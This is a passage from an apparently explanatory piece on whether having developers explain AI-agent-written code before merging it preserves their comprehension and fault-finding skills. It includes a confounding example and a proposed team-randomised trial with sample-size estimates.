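Explaining code before keeping it is the best choice on current evidence, at least for beginners and for changes where a mistake would have serious consequences. It mainly helps with comprehension, though. Developers who want to keep the ability to find faults without AI should probably also practise doing so, although nobody has measured how much practice they need.

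### Why good habits may not transfer

Telling everyone to copy the people who used AI and still scored well may not raise scores, because those people may already have been stronger programmers. Suppose a company has ten strong programmers, who score 80 on a test however they use AI, and ten weak ones, who score 40. Seven of the strong programmers and two of the weak ones ask the AI only about concepts. Those nine average 71, and the other eleven average 51. If the company tells everyone to ask only about concepts, the overall average stays at 60, because the habit doesn't affect anyone's score.

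Even a helpful habit may not help people who are told to adopt it. Someone who doesn't understand asynchronous code may not know which concept to ask about. Someone in a hurry may ask one question to satisfy the rule, skip the answer and then request the code. Fan distinguishes the conditions a researcher assigns from the share of the thinking a person does. Three of the experiments Fan reviews randomised the kind of help people got, but none randomised how much thinking they did themselves. The explanation requirement still worked, perhaps because participants couldn't satisfy it without thinking.

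### A trial across an employer's teams

An employer could test whether requiring explanations works for professionals by randomly assigning whole teams to three groups. Developers in the first group would explain the main parts of each agent-written change to a colleague before merging it. The second group would get the same amount of extra review time to use as they liked, and the third would work as usual. If the first group did better than the second, the explanations would have helped, not just the extra time. Assigning whole teams makes sense because colleagues review one another's code and pick up one another's habits.

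Before the trial and again after three and six months, everyone would look for planted faults without AI, as in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues. Half the faults would be in agent-written code that developers had merged a month earlier, and half in code they had never seen. Oertel and colleagues didn't tell participants in advance that the study was about comprehension, so that nobody would study the code unusually closely. In this trial, employees would have to know that they would be tested, but not on which changes.

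The researchers should also check a sample of the explanations to see whether they are real, and record how much work each team finishes. Managers shouldn't see individual scores, because developers would then prepare for the test and worry about their jobs. Teams in the other two groups could adopt the practice afterwards if it works, which would make them easier to recruit.

Because teammates tend to resemble one another, a trial that assigns whole teams needs more people than one that assigns individuals. If each team has six developers and differences between teams account for a tenth of the variation in scores, each group would need about 23 teams to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Three groups would therefore need 69 teams, or about 410 developers. An employer with 24 teams could detect only differences of about 0.5 or larger. Fan advises researchers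 studying everyday use of AI to plan for effects of 0.1 to 0.2, and detecting those would take thousands of people. A trial with no clear result therefore wouldn't prove the practice useless.

If the teams that explain their code find more faults in their own merged changes but not in unfamiliar code, the practice helps them understand the code they ship but doesn't make them better programmers. That would be reason enough for many employers to keep it, but they would still need another way to keep developers' skills from fading.
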